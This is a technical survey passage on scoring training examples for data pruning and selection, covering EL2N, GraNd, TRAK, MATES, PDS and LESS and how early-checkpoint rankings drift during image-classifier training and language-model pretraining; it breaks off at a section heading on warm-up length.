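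Paul and colleagues trained ResNets, a standard family of image-recognition networks, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes instead of ten) and CINIC-10, a larger ten-class set. A full training run took 200 epochs. They computed EL2N early in training, mostly at epoch 10 or 20, and averaged it over ten runs. Then they discarded the lowest-scoring images and trained new, randomly initialized networks on the rest.

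Discarding half of CIFAR-10 in this way did not reduce accuracy. About a quarter of CIFAR-100 could be discarded, with a loss of one percentage point according to one passage of the paper and no loss according to another. Training on each subset took as many steps as training on the full dataset, so pruning reduced the amount of data but did not shorten the training. Ten scoring runs of 20 epochs each also add up to 200 epochs, as much as training the target model once. Some of that extra computation is avoided if the scoring runs also serve as a search for good training settings. EL2N scores averaged over nine runs with different settings worked as well for pruning as scores averaged over nine runs with the best settings.

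Paul and colleagues compared EL2N with the forgetting score, which counts how often a network goes from classifying an image correctly to misclassifying it and normally requires a full training run. Pruning with EL2N scores from epoch 20 worked about as well as pruning with forgetting scores from all 200 epochs, and the two rankings correlated more strongly than those of any other pair of scores in the comparison. Toneva and colleagues, who introduced the forgetting score, compared its early and late rankings directly. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early rankings correlated well with late ones after about 25 epochs, and the correlation stabilised after 75.

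Paul and colleagues concluded that training roughly preserves the order of examples by importance. Their pruning results support a weaker claim, because dropping half of the data tests only whether an early score puts most images in the correct half of the ranking.

Another of their experiments suggests why the easy half might be recognisable so soon. They stopped a run at some epoch, made two copies of the network, and finished training each copy with different random batches. They measured the training error along the straight line between the two sets of final parameters. If the error does not rise along the line, the two copies are in the same low-error region, and the randomness of the later batches made little difference. For the 1,000 images with the lowest EL2N scores, the error did not rise even when the copies split very early, whereas for the 1,000 highest-scoring images it still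 rose unless they split much later.

### Scores from untrained networks

The original 2021 version of the paper reported that GraNd worked even at initialisation, before any training. It reported that models trained on the resulting subsets did significantly better than those trained on random subsets, and sometimes nearly as well as those trained on the full dataset. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, could not reproduce this. Kirsch had suspected that GraNd at initialisation mostly measured the input norm, the length of the vector of an image's pixel values.

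A linear classifier shows why. It multiplies the image x by a weight matrix and converts the results into class probabilities p. With the label vector y as before, the gradient of the loss for the weights of class j is (pⱼ − yⱼ)x, and the length of the whole gradient is

‖∇ℓ‖ = ‖p − y‖ · ‖x‖

An untrained classifier gives each of C classes a probability of about 1/C. The first factor is then about √(1 − 1/C) whatever the label, or 0.95 for ten classes, so only the input norm distinguishes one image from another.

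The point about labels also applies to deep networks, although their gradients are more complicated. The initial weights don't depend on the labels, so the classes are interchangeable. Relabelling a picture of a dog as a truck therefore leaves its expected GraNd score at initialization unchanged, even though it turns a useful example into a harmful one. With only a few random networks, the scores for the two labels may differ by chance, but averaging over more networks reduces the difference.

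Kirsch found that the scores fell into two groups by rank correlation on CIFAR-10. In the first, GraNd at initialisation had a very high Spearman correlation with the input norm in two of three implementations, and a lower but still strong one in the third. In the second, GraNd at epoch 20, EL2N at epoch 20 and the forgetting score at epoch 200 correlated strongly with one another. There was little correlation between the two groups, so GraNd's ranking a tenth of the way through training is almost unrelated to its ranking at initialisation.

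The pruning results followed the same pattern. GraNd at initialisation did about as well as the input norm, and neither beat random selection. In a fast implementation that trains for 12 epochs, GraNd at initialisation did worse than random. GraNd computed at epoch 20 of 200, or at epoch 1 of 12 in the fast version, did about as well as EL2N.

Kirsch traced the original result to a bug in Flax, the software library Paul and colleagues used. When a program requested the checkpoint from step 0, Flax treated the zero as a missing value and loaded the latest checkpoint instead, so the scores supposedly taken before training came from trained networks. Paul and colleagues have since published a corrected version, in which they state that scores at initialisation do not perform well.

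In the corrected paper, Paul and colleagues also tested three scores that ignore the label, such as the distance between the network's prediction and an even spread over the classes. They computed each score at initialisation and at epoch 20, and used it to discard half of CIFAR-10. Even at epoch 20, none did significantly better than random selection, whereas EL2N did. Scores of this kind therefore work only if the network has had some training and the score compares its prediction with the label.

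### Why influence estimates can work without training

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, obtained a result that seems to contradict Kirsch's. They computed influence estimates on randomly initialised models, using a logistic regression and a three-layer network for handwritten digits and a ResNet-9 for the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10. Each experiment used 5,000 training images and 500 test images.

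TRAK's linear datamodeling score was clearly above zero, and it improved as Zhang and colleagues averaged over a larger number of random networks. TracIn and the classical influence function also did better than chance, but not as well as TRAK. A fourth method was close to chance. In a separate test with 10% of the labels flipped in sets of 1,000 examples, TRAK scores from untrained models identified the flipped labels better than chance.

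The linear classifier explains how both results can be true. For a training example with image x and label y, and a test example with image x′ and label y′, the inner product of the gradients is

∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′) = [(p − y) · (p′ − y′)] (x · x′)

If every predicted probability is 1/C, the factor in square brackets is 1 − 1/C when the two labels match and −1/C when they differ. For ten classes, that is 0.9 or −0.1. A training image that resembles the test image therefore counts as helpful if it has the same label and harmful if it has a different one. Relabelling a picture of a dog as a truck changes the sign of its score for similar pictures of dogs. Averaging over random networks does not remove this effect, because the score itself compares the two labels.

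GraNd is the special case in which an example is compared only with itself. The labels always match, so the factor is 0.9 for every image, and the square root of the inner product is the gradient length described earlier. In a deep network, similarity is measured between random features instead of raw images. This measure is cruder than a trained network's but still informative.

The two studies also used different tests. Kirsch measured training outcomes after pruning, while Zhang and colleagues measured effect prediction on random subsets.

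Besides the inner product, TRAK uses Q, the matrix of one minus the probability of each correct label, and an inverse matrix, (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹, which accounts for overlap among the training gradients. The inverse matrix is more important, and it can be computed from an untrained network. In an ablation on trained networks for a two-class version of CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues obtained a linear datamodeling score of 0.499 with the standard formula. Leaving out Q reduced the score to 0.391, and leaving out the inverse matrix reduced it to 0.056. Before training, Q is nearly the same for every example and adds almost nothing.

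### How TRAK improves with training

Park and colleagues also measured how TRAK's accuracy depends on training length. They computed scores for CIFAR-10 from networks trained for 1 to 25 epochs, averaging over 100 networks each time.

| Epochs of training | Linear datamodeling score | Share of the 25-epoch value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 32% |
| 5 | 0.204 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.265 | 86% |
| 15 | 0.293 | 95% |
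| 25 | 0.308 | 100% |

Gradients from later in training predicted effects better, but most of the improvement came in the first ten epochs. Someone with a fixed compute budget might therefore reasonably prefer many short runs to a few long ones.

Park and colleagues mention that this pattern may arise because TRAK treats a network's internal features as fixed. Earlier research suggests that these features change rapidly at first and then stay roughly constant, so TRAK describes the later stage better. In some of the experiments by Wang, Deng and colleagues described earlier, however, a later epoch predicted retraining less well than an earlier one.

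If an untrained network scores examples badly mainly because its features are poor, a network with good features should score them well even before it has seen the target data. Zhang and colleagues found this with text, where TRAK scores from the pretrained language model GPT-2 had a linear datamodeling score of 0.182 on a fine-tuning dataset, compared with 0.161 for scores from GPT-2 after fine-tuning on it.

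### Keeping only a small share of the images

EL2N works well when half of CIFAR-10 is kept, but not when the subset is much smaller. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with other scores over a wide range of pruning rates. The table gives test accuracy in per cent after training on the remaining images.

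| Dataset and share discarded | EL2N | Forgetting | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 95.2 | 94.9 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 74.7 | 75.5 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | 38.7 | 46.6 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 30% | 77.1 | 77.5 | 75.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | 8.9 | 26.9 | 45.1 |
| ImageNet, 50% | 67.2 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| ImageNet, 90% | 12.9 | 52.3 | 52.3 |

Early scoring may not explain the collapse of EL2N, because the forgetting score uses the whole run and also collapses on both CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet, forgetting only matches random selection at 90%. Another whole-run score, which adds up the margin between the correct label and the highest-scoring other label, does worse there than EL2N, at 9.9%.

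A larger part of the problem is keeping only the top-ranked images. Cho and colleagues instead sampled images at random, with probabilities that depended on each image's score and on how confidently the network predicted its label. The sampling favoured easier images when fewer images were kept. With 90% of CIFAR-10 discarded, this raised accuracy using the same EL2N scores from 38.7% to 87.0%, compared with 83.7% for plain random selection.

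Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, reached a similar conclusion by reversing the ranking. They used EL2N from epoch 20, averaged over ten networks, and forgetting scores from 200 epochs, on CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and a synthetic dataset. When they kept only a tiny share of the data, the supposedly least important examples trained better models than the supposedly most important ones, and a random mixture did better than either. They attribute this to redundancy, as in the earlier example of duplicates. A typical picture of a dog gets a low score but becomes valuable once pruning has removed the others like it. A score computed on the full dataset can't account for that, even late in training.

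Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Data Selection*, measured how unrepresentative such subsets are. They compared the average gradient of a subset I with the average gradient of the full dataset S at several checkpoints θₖ:

G(I) = Σₖ wₖ ‖∇L_I(θₖ) − ∇L_S(θₖ)‖²

Here L is the average loss and the weights wₖ are proportional to the learning rate. For an idealised form of noisy gradient descent, Inane and colleagues proved that if the discrepancy is small, training on the subset gives nearly the same model as training on the full dataset. For subsets containing a tenth of CIFAR-10, the discrepancy was about 0.8 when the images were chosen at random and 81 when they were those with the highest EL2N scores. Training on the random subsets gave 71.7% accuracy, compared with 29.7% for the high-scoring images.

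### One checkpoint or twenty

Inane and colleagues turned this measure into a selection method, which starts with a subset and repeatedly swaps an image in it for one outside it, as long as the discrepancy falls. They ran it with 1, 4, 10, 15 or 20 checkpoints from a 300-epoch run. The single checkpoint came from epoch 1 and the larger sets were spread over the whole run, so the experiment tested whether adding later checkpoints to a very early one would improve the selected subset.

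Using twenty checkpoints instead of one made no detectable difference to accuracy. With a ResNet-18 and 10% of CIFAR-10, the method reached 69.6% accuracy using one checkpoint and 69.9% using twenty. With 40% of the data, both versions reached 87.0%. Accuracy also changed little on CIFAR-100 and with two other network designs.

This is weaker evidence for early scoring than it looks. The method matched existing selectors but didn't consistently beat them, and its 69.6% is slightly below the 71.7% that Inane and colleagues report elsewhere for random subsets of the same size. If the selection itself brings no benefit, using better checkpoints can't help much. They also capped the search at 200 swaps in a subset of 4,500 images, a tenth of the training pool. Two searches from the same starting subset would therefore share at least 91% of their images, whichever checkpoints they used.

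The same paper gives a theoretical limit on data selection. It applies to any selection method that keeps a fixed share, less than a third, of n training examples and can consult v validation examples. For any such method and any learning algorithm, there is a classification problem on which the expected error is at least a constant times n/(n + v), even though a suitable algorithm could learn almost perfectly from some subset of the training set. Ruling out this failure would require a validation set far larger than the training set.

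### Wrong labels

Label noise creates a different problem, because a mislabelled image has a high error at almost any stage before the network memorises it. Paul and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 images by their EL2N scores at epoch 10, then trained on different bands of the ranking, each containing 40% of the dataset. The best band left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images even with the original labels, and it left out more after they randomised 10% of the labels.

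Freese and Theunissen randomly replaced 30% of the training labels, then pruned the lowest-scoring examples first, as is usual. Accuracy collapsed because this removed clean images and kept the mislabelled ones until the end. Forgetting scores computed over all 200 epochs failed in the same way, so scoring later in training would not have helped.

Reversing the order, so that images with the highest EL2N scores were discarded first, did help. On CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits, this worked almost as well as an ideal method that knew which labels were wrong and removed those images first. The scores at epoch 20 had identified the bad labels well, and the mistake was to keep images because they scored high. Freese and Theunissen acknowledge, though, that randomly replaced labels may be easier to detect than the errors in real datasets.

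### A score that favours easy images too early

Cho and colleagues describe a case in which scoring early changes the ranking. Dynamic uncertainty, a score from earlier research, measures how much the predicted probability of the correct label varies within a short window of epochs and averages that variation over all windows in the run. It is meant to favour images that are neither trivial nor hopelessly hard for the network.

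The network's uncertainty about easy images rises first, while it is learning them, and its uncertainty about harder images rises later. When Cho and colleagues computed the score at epoch 60 of a 90-epoch ImageNet run, the highest-scoring images were relatively easy ones, which the network predicted confidently by epoch 90. Training on the images selected at epoch 60 gave poor accuracy.

They correct for this by multiplying the variation in each window by one minus the average predicted probability, which lowers the score of images the network already predicts well. For example, suppose the predicted probability of the correct label goes from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.92 and 0.96 for an easy image, and from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a harder one.

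| Step | Change, easy image | Change, hard image | Change × (1 − average), easy | Change × (1 − average), hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| Second | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.017 | 0.035 |
| Third | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.025 |

The adjusted and unadjusted scores both rank the easy image first at the beginning and the hard one first at the end, but the adjusted score switches at the second step and the unadjusted score at the third. Cho and colleagues proved that in a simple model with two training points and a small enough learning rate, the adjusted score always switches earlier.

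They computed the adjusted score after 30 of 200 epochs on the CIFAR datasets. With half of CIFAR-100 discarded, selecting examples by this score gave 74.6% accuracy, against 71.7% for random selection and 69.0% for EL2N. With 90% discarded, accuracy fell to 34.4%, below the 45.1% of random selection, but adding their sampling rule raised it to 54.5%. On ImageNet, they scored examples at epoch 60 of 90 and, with the sampling rule, reached 60.0% accuracy on a tenth of the data, compared with 52.3% for random selection.

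Early scoring helped when some labels were wrong. Networks tend to memorise mislabelled images late, so early in training their predictions for these images vary little and the scores stay low. With 20% of the labels in CIFAR-100 corrupted, Cho and colleagues scored the images after 50 epochs, and nearly all of the first 10% they discarded were mislabelled. Discarding up to 70% of the images still gave better accuracy than training on the full noisy dataset.

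This score is therefore best computed before the end of training. Cho and colleagues varied the scoring period on CIFAR-100 from 20 epochs to the full 200, and the longer periods produced worse subsets because the score then put too much weight on difficult images.

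## How much do example rankings drift during language-model pretraining?

Language-model pretraining usually draws passages from a pool far larger than the available compute can cover and uses each one once, whereas an image classifier trains on the same pictures many times. A developer who scores that pool with a checkpoint is therefore choosing data for a model that will keep changing as it trains on the selection.

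### Testing one passage at a time

Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, tried to keep the scores up to date. They trained models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on C4, a large collection of web text, for 50,000 steps and 25 billion tokens. Their method, also called MATES, changes the training data every 10,000 steps:

1. Train the model on randomly chosen text for the first 10,000 steps.
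2. Take a held-out passage, give the current model a single training step on it, and record how much the loss on a reference set falls. Go back to the checkpoint and repeat this for 80,000 passages.
3. Fine-tune BERT, a much smaller language model, to predict these recorded values from the text of the passages.
4. Score the whole pool with BERT and draw a fifth of it at random, favouring passages with high scores.
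5. Train on the selected text for 10,000 steps, then probe another 20,000 passages with the new checkpoint, update BERT and select again.

The reference set holds 1,024 passages from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. If L is the loss on that set, the score of passage x at checkpoint θ is

score(x) = L(θ) − L(θ after one step on x)

A positive score means that a passage is helpful. For a small step, the score is close to gradient similarity, but the experimenters measure the change in loss directly. Each probe of the larger model takes about 2.5 seconds on one GPU. The 160,000 probes for a whole run would take eight GPUs about 14 hours, compared with four days for the training itself. Probing every passage in the pool would be far too slow, so the method needs BERT.

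### Predictors fitted to an old checkpoint

To test whether the updates matter, Yu and colleagues fitted two predictors that they never updated, one based on a checkpoint at 10,000 steps and the other on one at 50,000 steps, both from models trained on random data. They then computed fresh scores at a series of checkpoints and compared them with the predictions. The Spearman correlation stayed below 0.5 for both fixed predictors. For the updated predictor, it rose during the run and reached about 0.7 at 40,000 steps.

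These figures mix two sources of error. The true scores may have changed since the fixed predictor was fitted, or BERT may never have predicted them well. If the two errors are independent, the correlations roughly multiply. For example, if a predictor correlates at 0.7 with the scores it was fitted to, and those scores correlate at 0.7 with the true scores at a later checkpoint, the predictor would correlate at only about 0.49 with the later scores. A result just below 0.5 is therefore compatible with fairly stable rankings. The updated predictor also had more data to learn from, up to 140,000 probes by step 40,000.

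Yu and colleagues also report how four passages rank among 80,000 random ones when probed with the 1-billion-parameter model. Ranks start at zero, and a lower rank means a higher score.

| Passage | Rank near the top | Rank at another checkpoint | Position at the other checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biblical-style narrative from a blog | 0 at 10,000 steps | 6,376 at 20,000 steps | top 8% |
| Wikipedia text on American football | 1 at 20,000 steps | 22,998 at 30,000 steps | top 29% |
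| Slides on critical thinking in universities | 3 at 30,000 steps | 452 at 40,000 steps | top 0.6% |
| Web page on forklift training | 1 at 40,000 steps | 5,954 at 10,000 steps | top 8% |

The blog passage fell from rank 0 to rank 6,376 but stayed in the top 8%. A cut-off at the best fifth would still have kept it and would have dropped only the football passage. If the two rankings were unrelated, the expected rank would be about 40,000. Passages chosen from the very top of one ranking are also almost certain to rank lower in any other, because part of an extreme score is usually specific to that checkpoint. The table shows that the top of the ranking changes, but none of these passages went from very helpful to harmful.

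Yu and colleagues interpret the four passages as a progression from simple narrative to factual knowledge and then to specialised text, but four examples are too few to do more than illustrate one.

### Drift without a predictor

Comparing the probed scores directly between checkpoints removes BERT's errors. Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*. They trained a code model with about 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and probed the same 20,000 code samples, 2,000 from each of ten languages, at five checkpoints. Their reference sets came from seven programming benchmarks. The learning rate was constant for most of the run, so changes in step size should not explain much of the drift.

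| Checkpoints compared (billions of tokens) | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| 20 and 40 | 0.56 |
| 20 and 60 | 0.37 |
| 20 and 80 | 0.29 |
| 20 and 100 | 0.26 |
| 60 and 80 | 0.60 |
| 80 and 100 | 0.69 |

Xing and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the ranking of individual examples drifts. A fifth of the way through training, the ranking had little in common with the final one. Rankings from neighbouring checkpoints agreed more closely later in training. The study did not report how closely rankings from two finished models trained with different random seeds agree, so the highest agreement that a perfect early score could reach is unknown.

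Much of the reshuffling involves samples that hardly matter, because the scores cluster around zero, where a tiny change can move a sample past thousands of others. Xing and colleagues therefore checked how often samples with low scores at one checkpoint also had low scores at another. Of the samples below the mean at 20 billion tokens, 69% were also below it at 100 billion, compared with about half by chance. When they counted only samples at least half a standard deviation below the mean, the share rose to 79% or 88% (the paper gives both figures). High scores were less stable. For helpful samples, the corresponding share between the 40 and 100 billion token checkpoints was 68%, and the stricter cutoff raised it only to 73%. Early scores may therefore be safer for discarding the worst data than for finding the best.

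The choice of reference set mattered at least as much as the choice of checkpoint. At the final checkpoint, scores based on different benchmarks were nearly unrelated for most pairs, even when both benchmarks used Python. Scores based on DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, had a correlation of −0.38 with those based on one version of HumanEval, a test of writing short functions. Rescoring regularly with a poorly chosen reference set could therefore give worse results than scoring once with a good one.

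Predicting the scores was an even bigger obstacle. Xing and colleagues followed the MATES procedure using RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, as the predictor. The correlation between its predictions and the probed scores never exceeded about 0.16, and quadrupling the number of probes to 80,000 made almost no difference. Over a 100-billion-token run with a new selection every 20 billion tokens, the method did not clearly beat random selection. The updates could not help much because even a fresh predictor was much less accurate than an old set of true scores would have been.

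### One step and the whole run

Even fresh, exact scores would measure only the effect of the next training step. Xing and colleagues showed that this effect carries over to a short period of training. Starting from the final checkpoint, they continued training on either the 10,000 highest-scoring or the 10,000 lowest-scoring samples. The high-scoring samples gave better results on most benchmarks across five repetitions. The scores came from that same checkpoint, so the test does not show what a sample seen early in training contributes to the final model.

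Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, use a formula from earlier research that makes the gap explicit. Suppose that gradient descent gives example x slightly more weight at step t of a run that ends at step T. With positive values again meaning helpful, the resulting fall in the final reference loss is proportional to

∇L(θ_T)ᵀ [ (I − ηH) multiplied over all later steps ] ∇ℓ(x; θₜ)

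Here η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian of the training loss on each later batch. The one-step score replaces the reference gradient at the end of training with the current one and leaves out the product in square brackets, which describes how later training alters the change that x made.

Later training steps can reverse a ranking of examples. With learning rate η, each later step multiplies the change an example made to the weights by 1 − ηh in a direction with curvature h. In a steep direction where ηh is 0.001, about 37% of the change survives 1,000 steps and only 0.005% survives 10,000. In a flatter direction where ηh is 0.00001, about 90% survives 10,000 steps. Suppose one passage lowers the reference loss by 10 units through the steep direction and another lowers it by 1 unit through the flat one. A one-step score ranks the first passage higher. After 10,000 more steps, if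 the reference gradient in those directions stays the same, the first contributes 0.0005 units and the second 0.9. The first passage's contribution shrinks because later batches would have taught the model the same thing anyway.

Selected examples also affect one another's value, even when the scores come from the current checkpoint. Yu, Peng and colleagues compared selection by individual scores with a greedy method that accounts for the passages already chosen. The two selections diverged after about a hundred passages, fewer than a single batch in modern pretraining. Similar passages partly cancel each other's benefit, while a maths problem and a definition needed to solve it can make each other more useful. Rescoring more often would not solve this if the program still chose thousands of passages from each set of scores.

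MATES improves training despite these limitations, but the measured gains are small. Average accuracy on nine tasks rose from 44.5% with random selection to 45.8% for the 410-million-parameter model, and from 46.4% to 47.5% for the larger one. The reported standard errors are 1.3 or 1.4 points, about as large as the gains. But they appear to be averages of the nine tasks' standard errors, which overstates the uncertainty of the average accuracy. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of each average is about 0.45 points, and the gains are roughly twice the standard error of the difference. This estimate leaves out variation between training runs.

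A later comparison is consistent with this. On data that had already been strongly filtered, Yu, Peng and colleagues found that MATES raised a combined score on 22 tasks from 21.4 to 22.3 for a 412-million-parameter model and from 29.5 to 30.3 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

Comparing the updated predictor with the two fixed ones tests the effect of updating better than comparing it with random selection does. The fixed predictors' selections gave lower accuracy, especially early in training. Updating more often had no clear benefit. Between steps 40,000 and 50,000, Yu and colleagues tried making new selections more frequently, and accuracy was 45.7% with new selections every 5,000 steps and 45.6% with every 2,500, compared with 45.8% for the usual 10,000. At that stage of training, any drift within a few thousand steps was too small to affect accuracy noticeably.

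### Distance to the final parameters

Nishida and colleagues avoid both the reference set and the problem of looking only one step ahead. They measure whether an example moves the model towards the parameters that it eventually reaches. Let θ* be the final parameters of a run and Δₜ the change made at step t. The contribution of a batch is the reduction in squared distance to θ*:

‖θ* − θₜ‖² − ‖θ* − θₜ₊₁‖² = 2Δₜ · (θ* − θₜ) − ‖Δₜ‖²

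If a model has one parameter, which now stands at 0 and will end at 10, an update of +1 reduces the squared distance from 100 to 81 and contributes 19. An update of −1 contributes −21. For a single example k with its own share Δₜ,ₖ of the update, the contribution is

2Δₜ,ₖ · (θ* − θₜ) − Δₜ,ₖ · Δₜ

These values add up to the batch's contribution. The second term depends on the other examples in the batch, so the same passage can contribute more in one batch than in another.

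Published models provide only occasional checkpoints, so Nishida and colleagues treat all the examples between two checkpoints as if the model had processed them at the first. They tested this approximation on a 70-million-parameter model by repeating parts of its training and saving a checkpoint at every step. The Spearman correlation between the approximate and exact contributions was 0.59 early in the run, 0.81 after 10,000 steps and 0.95 after 100,000. The rankings are therefore least reliable early in training, the period that matters most for scoring from early checkpoints.

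The researchers applied the measure to 18 training runs. Six were runs of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The other 12 came from PolyPythias, a set of repeated Pythia runs that differ in initial parameters, data order or both. For each interval between checkpoints, they sampled 100 training examples from each of 26 subject areas and looked at the top and bottom 5% by contribution.

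In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, science and computing texts made up much of the bottom 5% during the first half of training. Later they became less common in the bottom 5% and more common in the top 5%, while literary texts took up a larger share of the bottom 5%. Difficult texts, as measured by the perplexity of the largest Pythia model, contributed relatively more in the middle of the run than at the start or end, which does not fit a simple progression from easy to hard material.

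The larger models showed a similar but weaker change in the bottom 5%. The models with 70 and 160 million parameters did not show it, and their share of science and computing texts at the bottom was still rising near the end of training. Nishida and colleagues suggest that smaller models pass through similar phases more slowly, so their training ends before the change occurs. If so, a small and a large model at the same step can rank subjects differently because they are in different phases. The top 5% showed no single pattern across the six sizes, so the shift from literature to science is less general than the main result suggests.

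Repeated runs at the same model size gave broadly similar patterns, except for one 410-million-parameter run whose training failed. Changing the data order affected the results somewhat more than changing the initial parameters.

### What if the endpoint were different?

An example's contribution depends on which parameters are treated as final. Nishida and colleagues replaced the last checkpoint of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, at step 143,000, with earlier ones and reranked the same examples. They averaged the results over five intervals that started at steps 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 115,000 and 130,000.

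| Step used as the endpoint | Spearman correlation with the original ranking | Top-5% overlap | Intervals later than the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | −0.554 | 6% | 4 of 5 |
| 70,000 | −0.174 | 32% | 3 of 5 |
| 120,000 | 0.566 | 68% | 1 of 5 |
| 140,000 | 0.997 | 97% | none |

The design of the test probably produces part of the negative correlations, which look like strong ranking reversals. Suppose again that one parameter moves from 0 to 10 and has now reached 8. Measured against the true endpoint, an update of +1 contributes 3 and an update of −1 contributes −5. If the endpoint is instead an early checkpoint where the parameter was 3, the same updates contribute −11 and 9. The ranking flips because the parameter has already passed 3 and would have to move back to reach it. With step 30,000 as the endpoint, this applies to four of the five intervals.

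The test shows that the measure is stable when the endpoint moves by a few thousand steps at the end of a run. It is weak evidence on whether the examples that help a model reach step 30,000 also help it reach step 143,000. Averaging over intervals before both endpoints would test that more directly.

Nishida and colleagues' gradient-similarity scores for single subject areas did not consistently show the shift from literature to science. With literature or hobbies as the reference subject, many of the lowest-scoring texts early in training were about science or computing. A passage can lower the loss on science texts while moving the parameters in a direction that later training reverses, so the two measures need not agree.

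The researchers acknowledge that distance between parameters does not measure behaviour. Two models can be far apart and make nearly the same predictions, and a large move in a flat direction counts as much as an equally large one that changes the model's output. Their formula for single examples assumes plain gradient descent, but the Pythia models were trained with Adam. Subject area also correlates with other properties of the text, such as difficulty. Most importantly for data selection, they did not train any models on different mixtures. The results therefore describe the path of existing runs and do not show that moving science texts to a later stage would improve a model. The measure also requires the final parameters, which nobody has when choosing data in advance.

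### Why early checkpoints can still choose better data

The PDS method in *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) selects data once, before the main run. Scores from early checkpoints led to better models than scores from late ones, which seems to conflict with this drift.

PDS gives each example a fixed weight and looks for weights that minimise the reference loss summed over the entire run. It scores example x by adding up inner products over the training steps:

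score(x) = Σₜ λₜ₊₁ · ∇ℓ(x; θₜ)

In ordinary gradient similarity, the reference gradient at step t would stand in the place of λ. PDS instead computes λ backwards from the last step, with J as the reference loss and H as the Hessian of the weighted training loss:

λₜ = λₜ₊₁ + ∇J(θₜ) − ηHλₜ₊₁

The vector λ combines the reference gradients from all later steps and accounts for how training changes the effect of an earlier update. An example scores high if training on it helps at later steps as well as at the next one.

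Doing this over a full run would take too much compute, so Gu and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter proxy model and saved checkpoints at 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 steps. They ran the calculation for 100 steps from each checkpoint and averaged the five sets of scores. They then trained a small language model to predict these averages, used it to score the full pool, and kept 40% of the data. They trained the target models on this selection for 100,000 steps. Average accuracy on nine tasks rose from 47.0% to 48.2% for the 470-million-parameter model and from 49.3% to 51.0% for the 1-billion-parameter model.

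They then varied the checkpoints:

| Source of the scores | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No selection | 43.2% |
| Five checkpoints, steps 10,000–50,000 | 45.0% |
| The same checkpoints, looking one step ahead instead of 100 | 44.6% |
| One checkpoint, step 50,000 | 44.0% |
| Checkpoints from steps 50,000–100,000 | 43.4% |

Selecting data with scores from late checkpoints gave almost no improvement over training without selection. The scoring model's predictions correlated with the late scores almost as well as with the early ones (0.48 compared with 0.52), so a poor fit is unlikely to be the main reason. Gu and colleagues suggest that a model explores a wide range of parameters early in training and settles into a local optimum later. Early scores would then help it reach a better region, and the last part of training can find the optimum within whichever region it is in. They did not test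 this explanation separately, and they report no repeated runs for the comparison.

Early scores can be useful even though rankings drift, for a simpler reason. A late score measures what would help a model that has already learnt most of the common patterns in its data, whereas the target model starts with none of them. In the two-weight model of dogs and sparrows, the example that affected only the shared weight fell in the ranking for this reason. Its lower score was correct for continuing the same run, but would undervalue something that a new model trained from scratch needs to learn. The late rankings of Xing and colleagues agreed well with one another, but that does not make them the right scores for a whole run.

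The studies also cover different periods. MATES and PDS both trained their models on batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so their step counts are roughly comparable despite differences in data and architecture. The whole 50,000-step MATES run falls within the period that Gu and colleagues call early. Rankings can change considerably within that period, as Lee and colleagues would expect if the model is passing through several learning stages. Even so, scores averaged over that period select better data than scores averaged over the next 50,000 steps. The lower accuracy from the single checkpoint at step 50,000 is consistent with this explanation, although averaging five sets of scores also reduces noise.

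MATES also suits developers who can change the data during training and want to know which passages will help next. Old scores become less useful to them as the model changes. PDS suits developers who must fix the dataset in advance, since they need passages that are useful over the whole run, even if those passages would not rank first at any single checkpoint.

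## Is a short warm-up run or a smaller model enough to choose fine-tuning data?

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and usually lasts only a few epochs. A developer can therefore do a pilot run on part of the real data, starting from the same parameters as the target model. Scores from a short run are more likely to hold for the final model here than in pretraining, where the target model starts from random parameters.

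### How LESS chooses its 5%

LESS, the method of Xia and colleagues, chooses instruction data (requests paired with good answers) for one target task at a time. Their pool held about 270,000 examples from four public datasets. The method has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, and save a checkpoint after each. The training uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. In Llama-2-7B these hold 135 million parameters, about 2% of the model.
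2. At each checkpoint, compute the update that Adam would make for every example in the pool, and compress it by random projection to 8,192 numbers.
3. Compute and compress the gradients of a few examples from the target task, and average them within each subtask.
4. Score every pool example against each subtask, and keep its highest score.
5. Fine-tune the target model on the 5% of the pool with the highest scores.

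The score of example z for subtask j is

score(z, j) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos( gⱼ(θᵢ), Γ(z; θᵢ) )

where θᵢ is the checkpoint after epoch i, ηᵢ the average learning rate in that epoch, gⱼ the average gradient of the subtask and Γ the Adam update. Adam builds its update from a running average of gradients, and at the usual setting the newest gradient gets only a tenth of the weight. The scores therefore depend on the warm-up run's recent history as well as on its parameters.

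The target tasks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TyDiQA (questions about a given passage, in nine languages) and BBH (difficult reasoning problems). The reference set for TyDiQA had only nine examples, one per language. Step 2 took 48 hours on one GPU, but the compressed updates can be reused for any number of target tasks.

### How much warm-up is enough

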